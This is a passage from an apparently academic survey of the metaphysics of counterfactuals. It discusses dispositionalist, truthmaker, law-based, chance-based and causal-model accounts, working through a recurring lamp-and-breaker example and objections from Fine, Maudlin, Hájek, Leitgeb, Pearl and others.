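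Worlds of this kind avoid Kripke's complaint about Humphrey. Humphrey's own powers and those of the voters make it true that he might have won, and the world in which he wins only shows what those powers could have led to. But the standard semantics also needs a ranking of worlds, and Kodaj suggests borrowing Lewis's. Under determinism, Lewis's closest worlds contain a small miracle. It is hard to see how a manifestation chain could contain one, since the powers in each state are directed at the next state.

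### Fine's partial states

Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics starts from states, which are parts of worlds, such as the state of a switch being down. Kodaj suggests that this approach may suit dispositionalists better than one based on whole worlds, because dispositions, like states, are local. According to *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?*, a critical discussion of Fine's theory, a state exactly verifies a statement if it guarantees the statement's truth and is wholly relevant to it. A state inexactly verifies a statement if it exactly verifies the statement or has a part that does. The "fusion" of two compatible states is the larger state they make up together. Snow falling in Toronto exactly verifies "it is snowing in Toronto", but the fusion of that state with someone's sitting in Paris verifies it only inexactly.

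Fine gives rules for complex statements:

- A state exactly verifies "not A" if it falsifies A.
- A state exactly verifies "A and B" if it is the fusion of an exact verifier of A and an exact verifier of B.
- A state exactly verifies "A or B" if it exactly verifies A, or B, or "A and B".

His truth condition for counterfactuals uses a relation between two states, t and u, and a world w, which holds when u is a possible outcome of imposing the change t on w. A □→ C is true at w if and only if every possible outcome of imposing any exact verifier of A on w inexactly verifies C.

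Fine does not formally define "possible outcome", but he intends it to cover both causal results and conceptual ones, as in "if Johnny had a child, his brother would be an uncle". A dispositionalist could say that, in causal cases, the outcomes are the states that the powers in t and w could jointly produce. If someone presses the lamp's switch, the outcome would include the lamp lighting but need not settle anything about Toronto.

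### Rocks and logical equivalence

In the standard semantics, logically equivalent antecedents are interchangeable because they are true in the same worlds. Fine thinks that no plausible theory of counterfactuals should allow this. His argument involves an infinite series of events. In one version, rocks numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on stand in a row, and none actually falls. If any rock fell, all the later ones would fall too, but the earlier ones would stay up.

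1. If at least one rock fell, some rock after rock 1 would fall.
2. If some rock after rock 1 fell, rock 1 would not fall.
3. "Some rock after rock 1 falls" is logically equivalent to "at least one rock falls, and some rock after rock 1 falls". So if at least one rock fell and some rock after rock 1 fell, rock 1 would not fall.
4. From steps 1 and 3, if at least one rock fell, rock 1 would not fall.
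5. The same reasoning applies to every other rock. So if at least one rock fell, no rock would fall.

The conclusion is absurd, and Fine blames the substitution in step 3. In his semantics, the fall of rocks 1 and 2 exactly verifies "at least one rock falls, and some rock after rock 1 falls". Rock 1 falls in the outcome of that change, so the counterfactual in step 3 is false. But no exact verifier of "some rock after rock 1 falls" includes the fall of rock 1, so the counterfactual in step 2 can still be true.

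Fine later used similar reasoning about permission, in a passage quoted in Corazzon's *Kit Fine. Annotated Bibliography*. God tells Eve that she may eat infinitely many of the apples a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Eating infinitely many of these is logically equivalent to eating infinitely many of a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, where a₀ is the forbidden fruit. But Eve would be wrong to infer that she may include a₀.

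Lewis's theory blocks the argument about the rocks at step 5, because it doesn't always allow infinitely many consequents to be combined. Suppose again that a lamp is 40 centimetres tall. In Lewis's theory, if it were taller than 40 centimetres, it would not be taller than 40.5 centimetres, nor than 40.25, and so on for every height above 40. But it doesn't follow that it would not be taller than 40 centimetres. Fine finds this restriction unacceptable. In *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox*, Bacon compares Lewis's and Fine's solutions to puzzles of this kind, finds both unsatisfactory, and prefers a third. The argument about the rocks is therefore not decisive evidence for replacing worlds with states.

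More ordinary evidence also supports Fine's view. "If Sue took her pills or the cyanide, she would get better" sounds false. It is true in Lewis's theory if the worlds where she takes the pills are closer than those where she takes the cyanide, but false in Fine's, because taking the cyanide is one way for the antecedent to be true. Lewis argued in *Possible Worlds Rejoinder* (1977) that philosophers must either explain away the evidence that such a sentence is about both alternatives or explain why logically equivalent sentences are sometimes not interchangeable.

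Fine's rule requires the consequent to hold for every way of making the antecedent true, which is too strict. *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?* gives the example "if it had snowed yesterday, I would have gone skiing". One way for it to snow is for a hundred feet to fall, which would have kept the speaker at home, so the rule makes the sentence false. A weaker rule, requiring the consequent to hold for at least one way, would make the sentence true, but it would also make "if it had snowed yesterday, I would not have gone skiing" true.

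A dispositionalist could repair the account by considering only the closest worlds where it snows, but that would bring back both worlds and similarity. They could instead consider only changes that actual things were sufficiently disposed to bring about. This would rule out a hundred feet of snow, since yesterday's clouds had hardly any disposition to drop that much. But the restriction would have to be looser in contexts where someone asks what would have happened if the clouds had dropped that much.

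### Do partial states answer Kodaj?

Fine's semantics still needs a very large state in the Nixon example. Every outcome of pressing the button has to verify that energy is conserved throughout history. Unless a single general fact can verify this, the outcome has to include the energy at every moment, which makes it about as large as a world.

It does give a dispositionalist a way to resist Kodaj's more general claim that every possibility belongs to something world-sized. An outcome, like a chain under C1, can leave it open whether energy is always conserved. Closing that gap required treating S as interchangeable with "S and E, or S and not-E", a kind of substitution that Fine rejects. The drawback is that some truisms are no longer true. If an outcome of pressing the switch includes nothing about Toronto, it doesn't verify "it is snowing in Toronto or it isn't". So it is not true that,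 if the owner had pressed the switch, it would be snowing in Toronto or not.

An account that uses partial states can still include possible worlds. In *Counterfactual Worlds*, Brast-McKie (2025) extends Fine's framework to tensed counterfactuals and defines possible worlds in terms of states and times instead of taking them as basic.

### Possibilities beyond actual powers

Whether dispositionalists use chains, worlds or states, actual dispositions can lead to only some of them. Allen (2016), in *From Possibility to Properties?*, gives two examples of how far these dispositions reach. Allen's eldest great-granddaughter could be a famous mathematician, even though Allen has no great-granddaughter, because actual things have powers to produce people who would have further powers. The Golden Gate Bridge could melt because it has a potentiality to do so, though a very small one.

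Alien properties, which nothing actual has, are harder to account for. Allen's example is a power like gravity that makes massive objects repel each other. Kodaj lists three responses. A dispositionalist can deny that such a power is possible, since nothing actual could produce it. Or they can say that God has the power to create things with alien properties, but Ross Cameron objects that God's powers are no easier to know about than possibilities are. A Platonist can say that the alien power exists as an abstract universal that nothing has, but this gives up much of dispositionalism's original appeal, which was to explain possibilities by the powers of ordinary things. Denying the possibility is the simplest response, and it makes no difference to counterfactuals about lamps.

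Another of Cameron's examples is harder to dismiss. It seems possible that none of the contingent things that actually exist had ever existed, but none of them has the power to bring that about. Livanios (2025), in *Dispositionalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Pure Powers*, raises a similar problem about powers themselves. He adapts Neil Williams's view that each power contains a "blueprint" for how it acts in combination with every other power, and that this blueprint makes it the power it is.

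Livanios asks whether one power, such as charge, could have been the only one. He sees no contradiction in a universe whose objects have charge and no other power. If such a universe is possible, something actual must ground the possibility that all the other powers never existed. Charge can't ground it, he argues, because the other powers are part of charge's essence, and nothing can ground part of its own essence. The other powers can't ground the possibility of their own non-existence either.

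A dispositionalist can reply that if the other powers are part of what charge is, charge could not exist without them. Livanios answers that a blueprint is intrinsic, so a power could have it whether or not the others exist. He also argues that Williams ties powers together to explain how they cooperate, and a universe with one power has no cooperation to explain. But then the main reason to think such a universe is possible is that it seems to involve no contradiction, and a dispositionalist who has already denied alien powers can deny this possibility too.

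Livanios's other case is a universe that has all the actual powers plus an alien one. The blueprint for charge would have to cover the alien power there. Since the blueprint is intrinsic, it would have to be the same in the actual world, where the alien power may not exist. Livanios concludes that the blueprint view can't allow charge to exist alongside such a power. He admits that the argument is weaker if a blueprint covers only some of the other powers.

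### Who has the power to make 2 + 2 = 4?

Arithmetic causes trouble for a different reason. Several dispositionalists define the possible as what something has the power to make true, and the necessary as what nothing has the power to make false. David Yates pointed out in *Dispositionalism and the Modal Operators* that nothing has the power to make 2 + 2 equal 4, or to make it equal anything else. By these definitions, it is necessary but not possible that 2 + 2 = 4.

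This violates what logicians call T, the principle that whatever is true is possible. Another basic principle, K, also fails. Under K, if P is necessary and "if P then Q" is necessary, then Q is necessary. Let P be "2 + 2 is not 4" and Q be "grass is green". P counts as necessary, because nothing has the power to make 2 + 2 equal 4. "If P then Q" also counts as necessary, because nothing has the power to make P true and Q false. But Q is not necessary, since grass can turn brown.

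Restricting the theory to physical facts wouldn't solve the problem. If the total energy of the universe can't change, then nothing has the power to change it, but nothing has the power to make it what it is either. A dispositionalist might use this against Kodaj by denying that every possibility is possible together with either conservation or its failure. But this reply would rely on the defect Yates wants to repair.

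Yates repairs the account by saying that P is possible if and only if P is true or something has the power to bring it about. P is then necessary if and only if P is true and nothing has the power to bring about its falsity. T follows immediately, and Yates shows that K also holds. On this view, whatever makes it true that 2 + 2 = 4 also makes it possible, and powers ground only the possibilities that are never realized.

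Vetter prefers to ground all possibilities in powers. She argues that the more a vase is disposed to break, the less it is disposed to remain unbroken. In the limiting case, something with no disposition to be otherwise is maximally disposed to be as it is. If numbers make it true that 2 + 2 = 4, they have a maximal disposition to be related in that way, and this disposition always manifests.

In *A strange kind of power*, Yates (2020) replies with dispositions that have a stimulus. If rain makes no difference to whether someone sings, they are disposed neither to sing when it rains nor to refrain from singing when it rains. So lacking one disposition doesn't always mean having the opposite one to the maximum degree. Vetter can answer that her potentialities have no stimulus, so the example doesn't directly concern them. But she still needs a reason to extend what is true of vases to numbers,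 which could not have been otherwise and don't cause anything.

Yates offers her a different argument. If making a statement true is a kind of metaphysical causation, then whatever makes "2 + 2 = 4" true has a power to do so. He leaves open whether this counts as a power.

### What the repairs cost

Allen argues that repairs like Vetter's take away the simplicity that made dispositionalism attractive. Lewis's modal realism requires belief in countless universes, but its only kinds of entity are individuals and sets. It also explains modality in non-modal terms and provides a clear test for when two properties are the same. Dispositionalism originally offered less than modal realism but was easier to accept, because it relied on powers such as solubility, which people know from experience.

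After the repairs, potentialities come in degrees, and some are potentialities for further potentialities. Some are not causal, some manifest all the time, and some may belong to abstract objects. Nobody has experienced the bridge's minute potentiality to taste of chocolate, another of Allen's examples. One of the main arguments for powers is that the best way to identify a property is by what it causes, but this argument doesn't apply to a potentiality that causes nothing.

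This criticism works against a theory that tries to ground every modal truth in potentialities. Yates's version avoids much of it by letting something other than potentialities ground arithmetical truths. A theory that covered only counterfactuals about concrete things wouldn't need to attribute powers to numbers either.

Allen's question about degrees is harder to avoid. A sugar cube that never touches liquid is highly disposed to dissolve, so the degree of a disposition can't be how often it actually manifests. It might be the range of circumstances in which the cube would dissolve, but that explains degrees in terms of counterfactuals. Vetter needs degrees to say which potentialities we can ignore in a given context, such as a good bulb's slight potentiality to burn out when someone presses the switch. If degrees depend on counterfactuals, her account of "would" is circular. She could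 avoid this by treating degrees as basic, or by identifying them with objective chances, but then chances would explain much of what she uses potentialities to explain.

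## Can laws, chances or causal models do the work instead?

If the degree of a potentiality is just an objective chance, a dispositionalist may not need the potentiality as well. Chances, laws of nature and causal structure all belong to the actual world, and scientists already rely on them. Philosophers have based theories of counterfactuals on each. Such a theory could do without both Lewis's other worlds and irreducible powers, as long as whatever makes the laws, chances or causal claims true isn't itself a power or another counterfactual.

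### Cotenability and the lamp

Goodman's theory already used laws. Roughly, A □→ B is true when A, the laws and certain further facts together imply B. Goodman therefore had to explain what distinguishes a law from an accidental generalization and which further facts are cotenable with A, meaning they would still have held if A had been true.

Suppose the lamp is in good order and nobody presses its switch at noon. What would have happened if someone had pressed it, given that the wiring was sound? If we also hold fixed that the breaker was sound, the laws imply that the lamp would have lit. If we instead hold fixed that the lamp was dark just after noon, they imply that the breaker would have tripped. The laws give no reason to hold one of these facts fixed rather than the other. Goodman accordingly warned that the problem of cotenability does not reduce "in any ready and obvious way" to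 the problem of law. Edgington thinks that every theory of counterfactuals has essentially this problem, which arises for Lewis in specifying which worlds are closest and for her in specifying which probabilities to use.

### Changing a state and running the laws forward

Maudlin, in *A Modest Proposal Concerning Laws, Counterfactuals, and Explanations*, offers a recipe that removes much of the difficulty. He has in mind laws that describe how physical states evolve through time, such as Newton's equations of motion or Schrödinger's equation in quantum mechanics. The recipe has three steps:

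1. Choose a moment, and take the complete physical state of the actual world at that moment.
2. Make the change that the antecedent calls for, and leave everything else alone.
3. Apply the laws to the altered state and see what follows.

In relativity, the "moment" is a Cauchy surface, a slice through space-time that every possible particle history crosses exactly once. Maudlin's example is the claim that the bomb dropped on Hiroshima would not have exploded if it had contained titanium instead of uranium. We take the state of the world at about the time the plane released the bomb, replace the uranium with titanium, and use the laws to work out what happens next. The bomb does not explode, so the counterfactual is true.

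For the lamp, we take the state at noon, put the owner's finger on the switch, and use the laws to work out whether the bulb is dark a second later. The darkness just after noon plays no part in the calculation, because we keep only facts about noon itself. We also don't need a small miracle, since the recipe starts from the altered state and doesn't describe how the world got into it.

Some of Goodman's problem remains in the second step, because changing one thing always changes others. Swapping the metals also changes the ratio of titanium to steel in the bomb. Increasing a particle's mass raises its momentum if its velocity is held fixed, or lowers its velocity if its momentum is. Newton's laws don't determine which to hold fixed, and Maudlin leaves that to context. If context permits several altered states, the counterfactual is true when the consequent follows from all of them, false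 when it follows from none, and otherwise indeterminate.

The choice of moment can matter too. In another of Maudlin's examples, a sniper shoots Tom, a politician, who is standing two metres north of Sue. Would Sue have died if she had been standing two metres further north? The bullet hits her if we move her after the sniper fires, but if we move her earlier, the sniper notices and adjusts his aim. Maudlin and several colleagues found this counterfactual hazy, but they had no doubts about a version in which a meteor kills Tom. The recipe predicts this difference, although the judgements come from only a handful of philosophers.

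Maudlin concludes that the antecedent works like a command instead of stating a proposition. "If Laurel weighed the same as Hardy" works like a command to fatten Laurel, so the pair would weigh over 500 pounds. "If Hardy weighed the same as Laurel" works like a command to slim Hardy, so they would weigh under 400. Yet the two antecedents are true in the same worlds. Lewis could reply that the wording changes the context, and therefore the ranking of worlds, but he would then need an explanation like Maudlin's of how it does so.

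### Coins, hands and infection

The recipe needs an addition when the laws are chancy. Suppose an irreducibly random coin toss lands heads, and consider the claim that it would still have landed heads if Maudlin had raised his arm a moment earlier. Running the laws from the altered state gives one future with heads and another with tails, so the recipe doesn't make the claim true. The philosopher Michael Redhead accepts that result. It conflicts with the physicist David Mermin's "Strong Baseball Principle", according to which tonight's game will go the same way whether or not Mermin watches it on television.

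The recipe has a worse problem when the antecedent is already true. The second step then changes nothing, but the chancy laws still produce both futures. So even though the arm was down and the coin landed heads, the recipe fails to make it true that the coin would have landed heads if the arm had been down.

Maudlin solves this by tracing the effects of the change. He calls a physical quantity infected if the second step alters it, or if the laws generate it at least partly from an infected quantity. Uninfected random processes keep their actual results. This also deals with Morgenbesser's coin, which puzzled Lewis. Betting on heads doesn't infect the toss, so the coin still lands heads and the bettor wins.

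Maudlin's appeal to infection is close to the dispositionalist proposal to keep any later fact that the antecedent has no power to affect. Both need a threshold for how much influence counts, because under Newtonian gravity moving an arm has at least a slight effect on every coin in the universe. Maudlin also admits that it may be impossible to localize infection in certain quantum states, and says our intuitions break down there.

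### What makes a law a law?

Maudlin takes lawhood as primitive, meaning that nothing more basic makes a law a law. Two worlds could therefore match in every observable respect and still have different laws. On Lewis's Humean account, a regularity is a law if it belongs to all the simplest and most informative true theories of the world.

Maudlin objects that accidents can be simple and informative too. In some universes that obey Newton's theory of gravitation, every star belongs to a binary system because of how matter was originally arranged. Lewis may have to count this regularity as a law there, but an astronomer would not. Likewise, if a law gives each toss of a coin an even chance, every toss might still land heads. If that happened, the simplest informative theory of that world would be that tossed coins land heads, which is not the actual law there.

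The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that we should distinguish worlds where a law's content is true from worlds where that content is a law. Newton's equations hold in the universe of binary stars, so that universe is possible given Newton's laws, whether or not it has an additional law. Murphy (2025) similarly complains in *A Modest Critique of Maudlin* that Maudlin does not clearly separate laws of nature from scientific theories.

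Schwarz's distinction lets a Humean use Maudlin's recipe too, because the recipe requires our laws only to be true of what follows the altered state, not to be laws there. This reply is less helpful with chancy laws. It is clear what it takes for Newton's equations to be true in a world, but a Humean who reads chances off the pattern of outcomes can't easily say what would make an even chance true in a world where every toss lands heads.

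Even for deterministic laws, a dispositionalist will ask why a regularity among actual events should bear on a press that never happened. Given Independence, the regularity entails nothing about that press. The Humean can answer that keeping the laws true is part of what people mean when they ask what would have happened, and that no further connection is needed. This will not satisfy someone who expects the breaker itself to determine what would have happened.

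Dispositionalists can say that laws describe what things do because of their powers. The philosopher Marc Lange lists Alexander Bird, Brian Ellis and several others as "scientific essentialists", who hold that the laws are metaphysically necessary. One of their motives, which Lange finds easy to understand, is that laws seem to need some kind of necessity to explain anything. On this view, Maudlin's third step follows powers as they manifest, much as Jacobs's chains do. Maudlin's recipe also solves a problem for Jacobs, who needed a starting point that excludes every possible source of interference. The complete state of the world at noon contains all the sensors and sorcerers there actually are, and no others. But this starting point is as large as the universe, which helps Kodaj's argument more than it helps a dispositionalist who hoped to avoid worlds.

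Lange thinks that facts about what would happen are basic and that they make the laws laws. If he is right, laws can help people work out counterfactuals but can't be their ultimate truthmakers.

### Why the past stays fixed

Maudlin's recipe runs the laws forward from an altered state, but he notes that they can also run backward. If the laws are deterministic in both directions, an altered state at noon has a different past as well as a different future. The recipe alone doesn't explain why people assume that the owner would have eaten the same breakfast if they had pressed the switch.

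The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer look for an explanation in statistical mechanics, which relates the behaviour of large objects to that of their particles. A cup of coffee's macrostate includes its temperature and volume. Its microstate is the exact condition of every particle, and a vast number of microstates are compatible with the same macrostate. If we treat those microstates as equally likely, lukewarm coffee in a cool room will almost certainly get cooler. But the laws governing the particles work equally well in reverse, so the same reasoning implies that the coffee was almost certainly cooler in the past and warmed up by itself. The physicist Josef Loschmidt raised an objection of this kind in the nineteenth century.

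In *Time and Chance*, Albert responds by adding the "past hypothesis" to the laws. It states that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one). Albert considers it a fundamental law, though not one about how things change. It excludes nearly all the microstates in which coffee warms up on its own.

Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, applies these probabilities to decisions. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, restates the rule as follows. "If I were to decide on D at time t, the probability of B would be x" is true if and only if

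P(B | D and M) = x

where M is the macrostate of the world at t, and P is the statistical probability. Loewer takes P to be an objective feature of the world, not a measure of anyone's ignorance. He treats the decision as something M leaves open, even if the microstate determines it.

At noon, M includes the working breaker, the owner's hand near the switch, the crumbs on the table and the owner's memory of toast. Given M and a decision to press, the lamp will very probably light. The owner also very probably had toast, because a universe with an orderly beginning seldom produces crumbs and memories of toast in any other way. This is still true if the owner decides differently, since that doesn't remove the crumbs. No matching hypothesis about the end of the universe constrains the future, so a tiny difference in the owner's brain can make a large difference later.

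Lewis also explained the asymmetry by the traces that events leave, but his closest worlds match the actual past exactly and then break a law. Under Loewer's rule, no law is broken, although the past would have been slightly different all the way back, in details too small for anyone to notice.

The rule keeps the past fixed only as far as M records it. Suppose the only trace of a coin toss in the owner's childhood is a microscopic one in the owner's brain, which makes a decision to press more likely if the coin landed heads. Then heads is more probable given a press than given no press, so the probability of a past event depends on a present decision. Loewer might call this harmless, since nobody could detect or exploit it. But an agent could care how the coin had landed, and causal decision theory would then need a reason to ignore the dependence.

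Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, objects more generally to methods that make no explicit reference to past or future, such as Albert's and Loewer's. She argues that recovering ordinary judgements doesn't explain why people care about counterfactuals, or why they should evaluate them one way rather than another.

The past hypothesis suits Humeans better than it suits dispositionalists. A Humean can call it a law because it adds a lot of information to a theory without making the theory much more complex. It is harder to see what could have had the power to give the universe an orderly beginning, since nothing came before. A dispositionalist could still accept the hypothesis as an unexplained fact about how the universe began and use powers to explain the rest.

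### Conditional chances

Edgington's strongest evidence that counterfactuals lack truth conditions comes from counterfactuals we are uncertain about. In one of her examples, a dog bites nearly every stranger who approaches, though nobody can tell when it won't. A stranger who kept away thinks it very likely that the dog would have bitten them if they had approached. On Lewis's account, the counterfactual is false, because in some of the closest worlds the dog doesn't bite. But it would be odd to think something very likely while knowing it to be false. Edgington holds that the stranger is instead judging the conditional chance of a bite given an approach, at a time when the stranger might still have approached.

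People are often unsure of the chances themselves. In *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, Hájek (2014) interprets her as saying that they should then average over the possibilities. The lamp's owner is 90 per cent sure that the breaker is sound. If it is sound, the chance of light given a press is close to 1, and if it is faulty, close to 0. The average is about 0.9, the figure used earlier to calculate the expected utility of pressing.

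Past chances alone don't always give the right answer. In another of Edgington's examples, her car breaks down and she misses a flight to Paris. She tells the mechanic that she would have been halfway there by now. He has heard on the radio that the plane crashed, and replies that she would have been dead. The crash had only a tiny chance beforehand, yet the mechanic seems to be right. Edgington therefore adds to the antecedent any later facts that bear causally on the consequent and are causally independent of the antecedent.

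Hájek objects that the plane might have crashed because it was overloaded. The weight of the woman who missed the flight would have made the overloading slightly worse, so the crash is not causally independent of her catching it, but surely we should still assume that the plane crashes. Edgington could reply by holding fixed the other passengers' weight rather than the crash itself. Their weight didn't depend on whether she caught the flight, and it makes a crash likely enough.

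Hájek also doubts that a sentence without a truth value can have a probability, because nobody can win a bet on it. Edgington might reply with a conditional bet, which is called off if the antecedent is false, but such a bet is worthless to someone who knows the antecedent is false. This objection matters less for decisions, because someone still deliberating doesn't yet know which antecedents are false.

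Leitgeb uses conditional chances too, but he holds that counterfactuals are true or false. On his account, A □→ B is true if and only if the chance of B given A is very high. So "if the match were struck, it would light" can be true even if there is a minute chance that it wouldn't light. He wants truth conditions that fit both ordinary usage and science, and is willing to correct ordinary usage where necessary. He doesn't claim that English speakers have chances in mind when they use counterfactuals.

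The usual formula for the chance of B given A divides the chance of A and B together by the chance of A. By one o'clock, the chance that the owner pressed the switch at noon is zero, so the formula would require dividing by zero. Leitgeb avoids this by treating conditional chances as basic, with mathematical rules that allow them even when the chance of A is zero. Hájek points out that these rules don't guarantee the existence of any particular conditional chance. He sees no reason to think there is an actual chance that planets would follow elliptical orbits given that gravity did not obey an inverse square law, since chances depend on the laws.

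Chances change over time, so on Leitgeb's account the truth of counterfactuals does too. He borrows an example from Luc Bovens. Johann invites Bettina to a party. His co-host, Ludwig, will toss a coin tomorrow and invite her if it lands heads, and she will come if either of them invites her. The counterfactual is that she would come even if Johann had not invited her. Before the toss, the chance that she would come without Johann's invitation is about one half, so Leitgeb counts the counterfactual as false. After the coin lands heads, that chance is 1 and the counterfactual is true. Edgington considers such shifts a mild objection to theories of this kind, because we usually expect truth to be more stable. In Bettina's case, however, the shift seems right.

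### Lotteries and pills

A threshold below 1 causes trouble for the logic. Hájek supposes that "very high" means above 0.999999, and imagines a lottery that has 1,000,001 tickets but is never held. Each ticket's chance of losing would be just above the threshold, so it is true of each ticket that it would lose if the lottery were held. Most logics of counterfactuals allow these consequents to be combined, which implies that every ticket would lose, even though one ticket would have to win.

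Leitgeb can give up the rule for combining consequents, but the rule is very plausible. According to Hájek, Leitgeb later proposed a version of his account that keeps the rule by making truth depend strongly on context. The lottery is less of a problem for Edgington, because on her account counterfactuals have no truth values to preserve, and a conjunction can be much less probable than its parts.

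Hájek's other objection is that "would" doesn't mean "would very probably". If a doctor says that your father would survive if he took a pill, and he takes it and dies, the doctor was wrong, though it may have been right to say that he would very probably survive. Under Leitgeb's rule, what the doctor said could still have been true at the time. This violates modus ponens, the rule that B follows from A and "if A, B". Leitgeb can reduce this problem by appealing to time. Once your father has taken the pill and died, the chance that he survived is 0, so what the doctor said is no longer true.

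Hájek thinks that even a conditional chance of 1 is not enough to make a counterfactual true. The chance that a radium atom decays at one exact instant is 0, but it might decay then, so he thinks it is false that it would not decay then. He concludes that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, and admits that this conflicts with common sense.

### Is a chance a disposition?

Chance can be understood as a disposition, but chance-based accounts of counterfactuals don't require this. Leitgeb deliberately leaves the nature of chance open. Humeans such as Lewis hold that the chances are whatever the best theory of the actual pattern of events assigns, so they depend on regularities. Others hold that a chance is a propensity, a disposition with a certain strength. On this view, a fair coin is equally disposed to land heads or tails when tossed.

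Propensities fit Edgington's and Leitgeb's accounts imperfectly. Paul Humphreys pointed out in 1985 that conditional probabilities can normally be reversed, but propensities don't seem to be reversible. If there is a probability that the lamp lights given that someone presses the switch, there should also be a probability that someone pressed the switch given that the lamp lights. The lamp may have a propensity to light when someone presses the switch, but its lighting has no propensity to have made someone press it. Leitgeb assumes that conditional chances can be reversed. A dispositionalist could say that only the chances of later events given earlier ones are propensities, and that the reverse chances can be calculated from them. This reply would cover most counterfactuals that matter to decisions, since those concern the effects of acts.

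Maudlin accepts propensities but derives them from chancy laws. Such a law assigns a probability to each later outcome, given the state of the world at a moment. If the probabilities for an event settle on a single value as we choose moments closer to it, that value is the event's propensity. He argues that propensities can't replace the laws, because a coin could happen to have equal propensities for heads and tails on every toss without any law requiring it. A dispositionalist may deny that this is possible, since the example makes the coin's propensity a matter of luck rather than part of its nature.

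A propensity theorist must also avoid explaining a coin's even chance of landing heads by saying that it would land heads about half the time if tossed repeatedly. That explanation is itself a counterfactual, so an account of counterfactuals in terms of chance would be circular.

### Pearl's three steps

Causal models begin with smaller pieces of the world. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents a system by variables and structural equations, each of which states how one variable depends on its direct causes. Four variables are enough for the lamp, and each is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". S is whether someone presses the switch, F is whether the breaker has the fault, C is whether the breaker stays closed, and L is whether the lamp lights. The equations are

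C = not (S and F)

L = S and C

The equations should be read from right to left. The press (S) and the fault (F) determine what the breaker does, and the press and the breaker determine whether the lamp lights. Nothing in the model determines S or F.

Pearl evaluates a counterfactual by updating on the evidence, intervening to make the antecedent true, and then predicting the result. Suppose the fault has a prior probability of 0.1 and nobody presses the switch at noon. The table compares an untested breaker with one that tripped when the owner pressed the switch at nine and has since been reset.

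| Step | Untested breaker | Breaker that tripped at nine |
|---|---|---|
| Update on the evidence | The fault has a probability of 0.1, since a dark lamp with an untouched switch reveals nothing about it | The fault is certain, since only a faulty breaker trips |
| Intervene | Change S from 0 to 1 | Change S from 0 to 1 |
| Predict | C = 1 and L = 1 with a probability of 0.9 | C = 0 and L = 0, so the lamp stays dark |

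When the antecedent concerns a variable that has its own equation, the intervention replaces that equation with the value the antecedent specifies. To ask what would have happened if the lamp had lit, we replace "L = S and C" with "L = 1" and leave S at 0. So it isn't true that the owner would have pressed the switch, although anyone who saw the lamp lit would conclude that the owner had. Interventions can exclude backtracking without ranking worlds or assuming anything about entropy because the equations already distinguish causes from effects.

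*Decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same method to a graph with probabilities. To evaluate "if last Wednesday had been sunny, there would have been more beach-goers", we keep the day of the week, set the weather to sunny, ignore the season that influences the weather, and recalculate the number of visitors. The post acknowledges that this leaves out how to turn an English antecedent into a list of variables to set. The choice of variable matters when the antecedent is an agent's decision, since one can set the act, the agent's internal state, or the output of a mathematical function.

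### Is modus ponens valid for interventions?

David Galles and Pearl compared the logic of causal models with Lewis's in 1998. They considered models without feedback loops, and counterfactuals whose antecedents only assign values to variables. Two principles capture the logic of these counterfactuals. One is that setting a variable to a value gives it that value. The other is that if an intervention would give a second variable a certain value, also setting that variable to that value changes nothing else. For example, if pressing the switch would leave a sound breaker closed, then pressing it while holding the breaker closed would have the same result. Both principles hold in Lewis's semantics, so Galles and Pearl concluded that causal models of this kind impose no restrictions beyond his.

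The agreement ends when one counterfactual appears inside another. Stern (2016) explains in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* that Rachael Briggs extended the causal semantics to such sentences in 2012 and showed that modus ponens fails. To see this with the lamp, suppose the breaker is faulty and nobody has pressed the switch, so F = 1, S = 0 and C = 1.

1. If the breaker were closed, then if the owner pressed the switch, the lamp would light. This is true in the model. The first intervention replaces the breaker's equation with C = 1, so the breaker stays closed when the second intervention sets S to 1, and L = 1.
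2. The breaker is closed. This is true, because nobody has pressed the switch.
3. If the owner pressed the switch, the lamp would light. This is false, because the breaker still has its original equation, so it would trip.

Lewis's semantics validates the inference because it satisfies weak centering, the condition that every world is among the worlds closest to itself. If the breaker is already closed, the actual world is one of the closest worlds where it is closed, so whatever holds in all of those worlds also holds in the actual world. An intervention that sets C to 1 leaves every variable with its actual value but changes how the breaker responds to a press, so the result is not the actual world.

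Stern keeps weak centering by revising a different semantics, Vann McGee's, in which modus ponens can fail anyway. He also has to give up the principle, which McGee accepted, that "if A and B, then C" is equivalent to "if A, then if B, C". Briggs's logic also resembles Fine's theory of states in that logically equivalent antecedents are not always interchangeable.

There may be a less drastic way to save modus ponens. The first premise sounds true only if "the breaker were closed" means that something holds the breaker closed. On that reading the second premise is false, because nothing actually holds it closed. If the phrase just means that the breaker is closed, as it is now, the first premise sounds false, because a faulty breaker that is closed will trip when someone presses the switch. The formal language represents both readings as C = 1, which hides the difference between them. That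 difference is dispositional, since a breaker that is held closed is no longer disposed to trip.

### What makes an equation true?

The equation for the breaker can't merely record what happens, because perhaps nobody will ever press the switch while the fault is there. It is commonly taken to state how the breaker would respond if someone intervened on the switch or the fault, which makes it another counterfactual. Pearl's method would still be useful, since a few equations generate answers to many questions, but it would derive counterfactuals from other counterfactuals without saying what makes any of them true. Stern notes that philosophers who use these models have given up Lewis's ambition to explain causation by counterfactuals. James Woodward, for instance, thinks the kind of similarity Lewis needed is best understood in causal terms.

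A dispositionalist can treat each equation as describing a disposition. If the breaker has the fault, it is disposed to trip when someone presses the switch. If the breaker stays closed, the rest of the lamp is disposed to light when someone presses the switch. We can then treat finks and masks the same way as in Jacobs's chains. If a sensor will cut the wire when someone presses the switch, we add a variable for the wire and an equation for the sensor, and the model correctly predicts that the lamp won't light.

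But a model without the sensor predicts light, and its equations don't show that anything is missing. Requiring the model to include everything that would make a difference brings back the circularity that dispositionalists face when they choose a system. Maudlin's recipe avoids this circularity by starting from the state of the whole world, but nobody could use it to calculate anything about a lamp without leaving out most of the world.

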